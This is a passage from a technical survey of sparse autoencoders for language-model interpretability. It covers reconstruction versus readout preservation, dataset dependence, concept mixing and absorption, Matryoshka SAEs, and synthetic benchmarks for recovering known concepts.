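Code A preserves the second readout exactly and distorts the first, while code B does the opposite. Their average distortion over all targets is also the same, so even a single readout score would not separate the codes. The distortion is mild here because both codes still distinguish the two tokens. The proof shows that the usual scores do not determine which readouts a code preserves, but measuring how much this matters in a real SAE requires experiments.

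A simpler problem shows how the two objectives set priorities. Ignore sparsity and suppose that the reconstruction can keep only a fixed number of directions. For data with mean zero, omitting a direction with variance $v$ costs

$$v \;\text{ under squared error},\qquad \left(\frac{v}{v+\mu}\right)^2 \;\text{ under readout preservation},$$

apart from a constant factor in the first. The readout cost levels off at 1. Once a direction has enough variance for a readout to use it easily, more variance does not make it more valuable. For the earlier variances of 4 and 0.25, with $\mu=0.25$, squared error makes the first component 16 times as costly to omit as the second. Readout preservation makes it about 3.5 times as costly.

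If every target counts equally, both objectives still keep the directions with the most variance, so they discard information in the same order. The order changes only when some targets have more weight than others. In this example, the second component would take priority if its targets had more than about 3.5 times the weight of the first component's.

### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE adds readout distortion to the usual loss. It keeps the squared-error term because a rotated copy of the activations would have no readout distortion, but the rest of the model could not use it.

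The first experiment used synthetic data in which the features that mattered for a declared family of tasks had low amplitude. An SAE trained to protect that family had 25.3% lower distortion than an ordinary SAE on new tasks from the same family, and it did better in all ten runs with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Compared with a control whose declared tasks Deshpande had scrambled across examples, the reduction was 14.1%, so only part of the gain came from using the right tasks.

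In the second experiment, Deshpande declared no tasks and weighted all targets equally. He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream after block 8, each with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. The decoder-preserving SAEs had 10.6–11.4% lower readout distortion than their counterparts and very slightly lower reconstruction error. Deshpande had chosen the weight on the new term beforehand, using separate, shorter runs. It was the smallest weight that reduced readout distortion by at least 10% while raising reconstruction error by no more than 1%. A larger weight reduced distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

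This is direct evidence that SAEs with nearly the same scores can preserve different information. The decoder-preserving SAE was clearly better on 67–69% of random targets but clearly worse on 9–10%, with no clear difference on the rest. These targets were arbitrary patterns over groups of 128 tokens, so the percentages are weak evidence about concepts that a person would name.

Deshpande tested named concepts on Pythia-160M, using probes to read out labelled concepts in 113 tasks from 60 families. When each probe could use only five latents, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one was 0.004 lower for the decoder-preserving SAE than for its ordinary partner (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower). When the probes could use all the latents or the whole reconstruction, the two SAEs scored almost the same. Preserving more linear information on average therefore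 did not gather concepts into fewer latents.

The evidence is narrow. The main result comes from three paired runs on one layer of one small model, and the Pythia result comes from a single pair. Deshpande also tested the reconstructions inside the frozen model, where the readouts cannot be refit, with mixed results.

### The training data decide what counts as large variance

Variance depends on the dataset as well as the model. A chemistry or medical concept has a small share $p$ of tokens in general web text and a much larger share in chemistry or medical texts. Training an SAE on a narrower domain can therefore change which concepts are worth a latent, even if the model and the loss function stay the same.

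In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used web text and the other used chat conversations. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-text SAE explained 75%. On web text, the chat SAE explained 74% and the web-text SAE explained 81%.

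They then looked at the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The two SAEs differed by only six percentage points in explained variance, so that metric understated their difference on a direction that matters for safety. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so chance differences between runs could account for some of this.

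Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how well a general SAE reconstructs specialised text. Their SAE for Qwen2.5-7B explained 72% of the variance on the educational web text it was trained on, but 57% on chemistry texts and 46% on Russian. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on United Nations debates raised its explained variance on debates from 69% to 85% and lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%. The number of latents stayed the same, so the SAE gained accuracy on debates by losing accuracy on general text.

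Their own method avoids this loss by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second, small one on its errors in the new domain. With 1,024 extra latents, about five of which are active at a time, explained variance rose to 73% on Russian text and stayed at 72% on general text. A sparse code could therefore capture much of what the general SAE had missed.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of clinical questions and answers. They compared these with equally large SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on general text for its Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance. Their example latents include "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while Gemma Scope's examples on the same subject matter include the word "often" and the articles "a" and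 "an".

Both kinds of latent are readable. The description of a Gemma Scope latent for forms of the word "get" scored 0.99 out of 1 at predicting the latent's activity, and the description of a latent for "taste sensations" scored 0.94. These scores do not measure whether either latent would help someone study a model's diagnoses. These are also selected examples, and the two sets of SAEs differ in more than their training text.

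Another option is to change how the loss averages over inputs. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tuned SAEs on specialised text and also tried a "tilted" loss,

$$\frac1t\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\,tL_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input $i$. For two inputs with losses 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with $t=2$ is about 2.7, and it approaches 3 as $t$ grows. Poorly reconstructed inputs therefore get more influence, which helps concepts that are rare even within the domain. Muhamed and colleagues report better detection of rare concepts, at the price of latents that give less precise control over any one concept.

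Better training data do not remove the problem. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. On requests from new sources, probes on a few SAE latents did worse than a linear probe on the original activations, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the full reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations. That probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so its result suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information, not just spread it over many latents.

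### Squared error as a neutral default

The case for squared error is that people usually train an SAE before they know what they will use it for. Consider a fixed linear readout with weights $w$. Compression changes its output by $w\cdot(x-\hat x)$. If $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction and has length 1, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb E_w\big[(w\cdot(x-\hat x))^2\big]=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{d},$$

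where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Minimising squared error therefore minimises the average damage to all such readouts. Deshpande's result that equal weights leave the order of directions unchanged points the same way. Deshpande also proves that the distortion of refitted readouts cannot exceed a constant times the squared error if the activations and reconstructions are bounded in size, so a sufficiently accurate reconstruction protects every readout. The trouble arises at the moderate accuracy of real SAEs, where the bound may be too loose to help.

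This neutrality depends on the units in which the network stores its information. Suppose the two components in the earlier example were the outputs of two neurons, and someone multiplied the second output by 4 and divided the weights applied to it by 4. The network would compute the same thing, but both components would have variance 4, so the optimal code would divide its bits equally between them. Cover and Thomas similarly warn that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although a listener would hardly notice.

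An obvious response is to rescale all directions to equal variance before measuring the error. When Deshpande added a loss of this kind to SAEs for GPT-2, readout distortion rose by about 12%. The comparison is rough because the SAEs were not matched on reconstruction error, but it suggests that low-variance directions often matter little and that giving them equal weight does some harm.

Declaring the important tasks in advance creates a different problem, because a loss that protects only those tasks need not penalize changes that do not affect them. An SAE built to preserve readouts for French and for DNA sequences could drop a concept that nobody listed, and finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to train an SAE without labels.

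## Why can the best sparse code mix several concepts into one unit?

If two concepts often occur together, an SAE can lower both its squared error and its number of active latents (L0) by using a single latent for both. Mencattini and colleagues work out when this happens in a simplified setting and show that the SAE with the best error and L0 can be one that mixes concepts.

### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

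Their model of the data starts from $n$ known concepts. Each concept has a direction $v_\ell$ and a switch $c_\ell$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. An activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present:

$$x=\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} c_\ell\, v_\ell .$$

A probability distribution over the switches determines how often each combination of concepts occurs. For an SAE with dictionary vectors $d_1,\dots,d_m$, polysemanticity measures how far each vector is from the closest concept direction:

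$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent whose dictionary vector points along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. If the concepts are perpendicular, an equal mixture of two contributes 1/2 and an equal mixture of three contributes 2/3. The measure covers only mixing, so a dictionary in which every latent copied the same concept would get the best possible score, 0. The score also depends on which concepts are on the list.

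The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest L0 that any SAE $\theta$ in a given class can reach within limits on both error and polysemanticity:

$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\inf_{\theta}\{R(\theta): D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\}.$$

Here $R$ is L0 and $D$ is the average squared error. The function has the same form as Blau and Michaeli's, with polysemanticity in place of perceptual quality.

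### Three concepts and two latents

Suppose that texts can involve three concepts, "court", "judge" and "recipe", and that an SAE has only two latents, which may both be active at once. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, that latents are either on or off, and that there are no biases. They also assume that each dictionary vector is a plain sum of concept directions. The reconstruction is then just a set of concepts $\hat S$, and its squared error is the number of concepts that belong to either $\hat S$ or the true set $S$ but not to both:

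$$|S|+|\hat S|-2\,|S\cap\hat S| .$$

Missing a concept that is present adds 1 to the error, and so does including one that is absent. The table compares two codes. The monosemantic code has one latent for "court" and one for "judge". The mixed code has a joint latent, which is active only when court and judge are both present, and a latent for "recipe".

| Concepts present | Probability | Error of monosemantic code | Error of mixed code |
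|---|---|---|---|
| Court and judge | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Court | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Court and recipe | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge and recipe | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.45** | **0.20** |
| **L0** | | **1.10** | **0.90** |

This is the best monosemantic code available because "recipe" is the rarest of the three concepts, so dropping it adds the least error. The mixed code has less than half the error and a lower L0. Its polysemanticity is 0.25, the average of 1/2 for the joint latent and 0 for the other. If the joint latent were also active when only one of its concepts was present, L0 would rise to 1.10 and the error would stay at 0.20.

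For monosemantic codes that never include an absent concept, Mencattini and colleagues prove the identity

$$D+R=\mathbb E\,[\text{number of concepts present}],$$

because each active latent removes exactly one unit of error. The expected number of concepts here is 1.55, which equals 0.45 + 1.10. The mixed code's error and L0 add up to only 1.10, because its joint latent removes two units of error at once. In the notation above, $R^*(0.20,\,0.25)$ is at most 0.90, while $R^*(0.20,\,0)$ is infinite, since no monosemantic code with two latents can get its error below 0.45.

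The mixed code wins in this example whenever

$$p_{\text{recipe only}}+p_{\text{all three}}>p_{\text{court only}}+p_{\text{judge only}} .$$

The condition omits the most common case, court and judge without recipe, because both codes reconstruct it perfectly. Merging helps because court and judge seldom appear apart, and it frees a latent for a concept the SAE would otherwise lose.

The joint latent for "court and judge" may represent a good concept, perhaps "trial". The measure would still count it as a mixture, because "trial" is not on the list. But someone who mistook the latent for a "judge" detector would miss every text with a judge and no court.

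### How strong are the theorems?

The paper's most general result is that $R^*$ never increases when the limit on polysemanticity is relaxed. This is because every SAE that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser one, so relaxing the limit can only add candidates. The result holds for any data and any class of SAEs, but it is weak because it allows $R^*$ to stay the same. For example, if only one concept is ever present at a time and the SAE has a latent for each, the monosemantic code has no error and the lowest possible L0, so requiring monosemanticity does not raise $R^*$. Mencattini and colleagues describe monosemanticity as always carrying a penalty, which this theorem does not prove.

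A second theorem gives how much more a monosemantic code needs than a mixed one. In the example, a monosemantic code with an error of 0.20 or less would need a third latent and an L0 of at least 1.55 − 0.20 = 1.35, compared with 0.90 for the mixed code. But the theorem assumes rather than proves that no monosemantic code within the L0 budget can match the mixed code's error.

The stronger results also rely on perpendicular directions and on/off latents, which real SAEs don't have. In this example, the mixed code still has a much lower error than the monosemantic code when some of these assumptions are dropped. If latents can vary in strength, the joint latent can reconstruct half of each concept when "court" appears alone. This gives an error of 0.5 instead of 1 and lowers the mixed code's average error to 0.10. If the SAE also has a decoder bias, the monosemantic code can always add 0.45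 of the "recipe" direction, which lowers its error to about 0.25.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be perpendicular. They penalized polysemanticity at varying strengths. Less mixing came with more error at a given L0, as the theory predicts.

### Feature absorption

Three earlier papers describe specific ways SAEs end up with mixed or misleading latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a readable SAE would have one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", both active on that word. Training can reduce the number of active latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the dictionary vector of the "short" latent and switching the general latent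 off for that word. The general latent then means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

The proof uses two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ for the general concept and $f_2$ for the specific one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the degree of absorption.

| Latent | Value when only $f_1$ is present | Value when both are present | Dictionary vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | $1-\delta$ | $f_1$ |
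| Specific | 0 | 1 | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

When both concepts are present, the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1+f_2+\delta f_1=f_1+f_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. Squared error therefore gives training no reason to prefer one degree of absorption over another. The sparsity penalty does. In their toy data, the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so the average sum of the latents' values is

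$$0.20\times 1+0.05\,(2-\delta)=0.30-0.05\,\delta .$$

Full absorption minimises this sum at 0.25. Part of the reduction comes from letting the second dictionary vector grow longer, but full absorption still lowers the sum, to about 0.27, when all dictionary vectors are fixed at length 1. A trained SAE learned the absorbed solution on these data, but it recovered all the concepts when they occurred independently.

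Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent identified tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The second latent's dictionary vector was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but the second latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

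Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than zeroing any other latent. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the latent's dictionary vector beforehand eliminated this effect. The SAE had kept the information, but in a latent where someone looking for first letters would not expect it.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The evidence comes from one spelling task, which is a suitable test because the correct answers are known. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

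### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. If there is only one latent for both concepts, a different problem appears. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this problem to the reconstruction error itself. The paper uses the same probabilities, with the general concept present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in a fifth of those.

Suppose that the single latent has a dictionary vector of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ from the general concept, tilted towards the specific one, and that its value is the activation's projection onto that vector. The average squared error is then

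$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error from the tilt when only the general concept is present, and the second is the error when both are present. A clean latent, with $\theta=0$, has an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when the angle is 13 degrees and the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the specific concept as of the general one. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, this ratio was about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the specific concept never appears without the general one, so mixing them doesn't make the latent active more often.

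Negatively correlated concepts also mix, but with the opposite sign. When the second concept was present in 10% of inputs with the first and 20% of inputs without it, the latent for the first acquired a negative amount of the second. In a language model, this could put a little "not Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry, an example from later work by two of the same researchers.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a stand-in for this. They are at least partly right for SAEs without biases. For example, if three independent concepts are present on 60%, 60% and 55% of inputs and an SAE has two on/off latents, the best monosemantic code drops the rarest concept and has an error of 0.55. A code that merges the first two concepts into one latent has a lower error of 0.48, even though no two concepts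 are correlated.

Real SAEs have biases, though, and a decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing concept. If both codes can use a bias and latents of varying strength, the best monosemantic code and the mixed code each have an error of 0.24, so merging the concepts does not reduce the error. *Feature Hedging* reports experiments consistent with this. When the two concepts were independent, the single latent represented only one, and the decoder bias picked up the other. In the experiment with the negative mixture, the two concepts still occurred together on 2.5% of inputs, so joint occurrence alone would predict a positive mixture. For SAEs with biases, correlation seems to predict mixing better than joint occurrence does.

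### Setting L0 too low

Mixing can also happen when the dictionary has enough latents for every concept. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) analyse an SAE that has two latents for two concepts but can use only one latent per input. Suppose the first concept occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and each has strength 1. With a clean latent for each concept, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.40. If the first latent instead tilts about 32 degrees towards the second concept, the SAE reconstructs inputs with both concepts much better and inputs with only the first slightly worse. The average error falls to about 0.15.

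They then trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular concepts, about 11 of which were present on each input. The SAEs had 50 latents, enough to represent each concept separately. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true concepts. With L0 set to 5, all its latents were mixtures of concepts, and its average squared error was 2.73. The correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who chose between the two by plotting error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

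In a smaller test with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away whenever the concepts were correlated, so bad luck in training does not explain the earlier result. No mixing appeared when the concepts were uncorrelated, which again favours correlation over joint occurrence as the cause.

Too high an L0 also produced mixtures but did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents in the 50-concept test were still correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered the true concepts once L0 was lowered to 11, but one that started with too low an L0 remained partly wrong after L0 was raised.

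Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. If latents contain pieces of the same concepts, their dictionary vectors should overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap between pairs of dictionary vectors was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small language models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was roughly the L0 at which readouts from a few latents worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so this suggests they are too sparse.

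The overlap is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at identifying the right one. For one of the models, it hardly changed over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

### Do wider dictionaries help?

Adding latents reduces hedging. In the toy experiments with correlated concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE learned both concepts when given a second latent. To measure hedging in a language model, they added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's dictionary vector should shift along the new latent's vector. To account for chance, they subtracted the shift along random directions.

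One latent added to an SAE for Gemma 2, for instance, came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero.

Extra latents also create more opportunities for absorption and feature splitting, which lowers L0. In the court example, a third latent makes possible a monosemantic code with no error and an L0 of 1.55. But a dictionary with seven latents, one for each combination of the three concepts, also has no error and scores better, with an L0 of only 0.95.

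### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training objective instead. Their SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and each one has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert^2 ,$$

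where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ is the list of dictionary sizes. For a model with 65,536 latents, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The "starts with S" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent. If that latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs, and its error on them rises from 1 to 2. This adds 0.05 to the average error over all inputs. If the sparsity penalty is small, this increase outweighs the penalty that absorption avoids.

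In Gemma 2, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, both at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Explained variance was 70% for the Matryoshka SAE and 72% for the other. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction at this sparsity would have picked the BatchTopK SAE, which had nearly ten times as much absorption.

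However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. If the smallest dictionary has only one latent for both "starts with S" and "short", its error is lowest at the 13-degree mixture described above. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel. A weight of 0.25 worked almost perfectly in a toy problem with one general concept and three equally common specific ones. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma 2, Matryoshka SAEs whose weights were multiplied by 0.75 at each step to a smaller dictionary beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures, but not all.

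*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not ensure that the same useful latents appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels. Another design, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), uses matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

### Is the cause the data or the training method?

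Mencattini and colleagues call polysemanticity a data problem. They conclude at one point that reducing it without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training distribution, not the architecture or the optimiser. Bussmann and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They attribute the failures of wide SAEs to a short-sighted training objective and think simple changes can overcome them.

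The results conflict less than these statements do. The Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption but explained two percentage points less variance, which fits a tradeoff in which a cleaner code has a worse score. The theory describes this tradeoff, and training with a new objective can produce the cleaner code despite its worse score. Mencattini and colleagues take a similar position in their conclusion, where they call for changes to architecture, optimisation and data together.

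The preference for the mixed code depends on the data. If court and judge appeared together without recipe on only 10% of texts, and each appeared alone on 20%, with everything else unchanged, the best monosemantic code would have a lower error (0.40) than the mixed code (0.50). The preference depends just as much on the limit of two latents. With three latents and no pressure on L0, a monosemantic code would reconstruct both datasets perfectly.

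Changing the data is also hard in practice. To separate court from judge, someone has to know that both are concepts and find enough text in which they appear apart. A language model may have many thousands of such pairs.

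## Do accurate sparse codes recover concepts that are known in advance?

Researchers can check an SAE's dictionary directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the concept directions themselves. They add up a few of these directions to make each activation, train an SAE on the activations, and compare its dictionary vectors with the original directions. In several such tests, SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well but missed most of the concepts.

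### Scoring recovery

The usual score for a true direction $v_i$ is its cosine similarity with the nearest dictionary vector:

$$r_i=\max_j \frac{v_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means some latent's dictionary vector points exactly in the concept's direction. A latent that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally scores 0.71 with each, so only a score well above that suggests a clean match. Low scores can arise by chance. Among 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it.

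Some studies pair latents with concepts one to one, so that no latent counts as a match for two concepts. Others also check when each latent is active, because a latent with the right dictionary vector can still activate on the wrong inputs.

### 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each concept was present independently of the others, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. The SAEs therefore had the right dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody can ensure for a language model.

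When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts.

In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent, which squared error favours. The most frequent 8% of concepts account for roughly 55% of all concept occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. The 43% figure therefore understates TopK's performance if common concepts matter most, but greatly overstates it if the aim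 is to find rare ones.

TopK's success with equally common concepts shows that ordinary training could find the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that TopK's strict limit on every input makes training less likely to settle on an alternative. BatchTopK differs mainly in applying the limit to the average over a batch, so a small change in design had a large effect on recovery. They regard TopK's advantage as an artefact of the simplified data, because it did not appear in their comparisons with partly random SAEs on real models.

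The concepts in this test occur independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues accept this as a limitation but argue that correlations would only make the task harder. That is plausible, given how readily SAEs merge concepts that occur together. Because the concepts were independent, co-occurrence cannot have caused the failures in this test.

Crowding may be a better explanation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a standard rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovering $k$ active concepts out of $m$, even with a known dictionary, should require at least a constant times $k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions. For 20 concepts out of 3,200, this expression is about 101, and the data had 100 dimensions. The rule doesn't specify the constant, but the test was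 probably near the limit of feasible recovery.

### Correlated and hierarchical concepts

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded benchmark. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time, so the same expression comes to about 210. Most concepts belong to one of 128 trees. A "child" concept can be present only when its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal", and two children of the same parent never appear together. Concepts are also correlated across the benchmark, and some are far more common than others.

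The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of concepts, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. It cannot represent every concept separately, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the latents it has. They measure how well each latent's dictionary vector matches a true direction and how well the latent's activity predicts when its closest concept is present.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor explained variance. Their F1 score for predicting concepts peaked at about 0.88, while simple supervised classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The concept information was therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs isolated it less well.

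Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Concept directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less variance, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more and recovered the concepts less well. Matching pursuit fits each new latent to the remaining error, so it can use accidental overlap between directions to reduce the error without finding the right concepts.

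Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. The recovery columns below give the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its nearest dictionary vector.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
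| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here, and the SAEs with better reconstruction generally have better recovery too. The two studies used different training settings and scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so it is unclear which type is best at finding concepts. The results suggest that reconstruction and recovery sometimes improve together, but not always, and an SAE with an explained variance of 0.89 can have a recovery score of only 0.5.

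The benchmark assumes that every concept is a fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat it as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to do better on a language model. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly those concepts are correlated, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesswork.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

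SAEs can fail to recover known concepts even when they have almost no reconstruction error. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, sometimes with half or all of the concepts arranged in parent-child pairs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every run, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary. The median concept's best cosine similarity was between about 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference.

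These codes were accurate but not sparse. At most about 8 concepts were present at a time, whereas the SAEs typically had 75 to 123 active latents. With more active latents than dimensions, even a poor dictionary can reconstruct almost anything. The experiment shows that low error alone is no evidence of recovery, but it does not test a code that is both accurate and sparse.

In theory, the best solution merges parent and child concepts, but none of the 200 SAEs contained a merged pair by Plascencia's definition, so training apparently did not reach the best solution. Theorems about optimal SAEs may therefore be poor predictors of what trained SAEs contain.

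### When is a sparse code unique?

A dictionary or code is identifiable if the data determine it, except for the order and scale of the latents. Hillar and Sommer proved that, under suitable conditions, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents must recover the original dictionary and codes. Their theorem assumes noiseless, varied data and a learned dictionary of the same size as the original. Garfinkle and Hillar's later result also requires varied data, but it allows for noise and guarantees recovery of part of the original dictionary even if the learned one is slightly too large.

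Hillar and Sommer also require that no activation has two different sparse codes. A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its vectors that can be combined, with nonzero weights, to give zero. If two different codes with $k$ active latents each produce the same activation, their difference combines at most $2k$ vectors to give zero. A spark above $2k$ therefore rules out two such codes for the same activation.

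Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the vectors (1, 0) for "court", (0, 1) for "judge" and (0.6, 0.8) for "verdict". The activation (1.6, 0.8) can be written as 1 × court + 1 × verdict or as 1.6 × court + 0.8 × judge. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, so error and L0 can't be used to tell whether the text is about a verdict or a judge. Guaranteeing a unique code with two active latents requires a spark greater than 4, and this dictionary has a spark of 3.

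Almost every randomly chosen dictionary meets the spark condition if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, as Garfinkle and Hillar note. But a trained dictionary is not random, and checking the condition for a large one is computationally infeasible in general. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give several reasons why SAEs may fall outside the theory:

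- SAE latents usually take only positive values, so a dictionary often contains both a vector $d$ and something close to $-d$. A value of 3 on $d$ and 1 on $-d$ then gives the same result as a value of 2 on $d$ alone.
- Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error. With error, it is not enough for different codes to give different activations. They have to give activations that are clearly far apart.
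- The encoder makes its choice in a single, nearly linear step, which may be too simple to find the right code even with the right dictionary.

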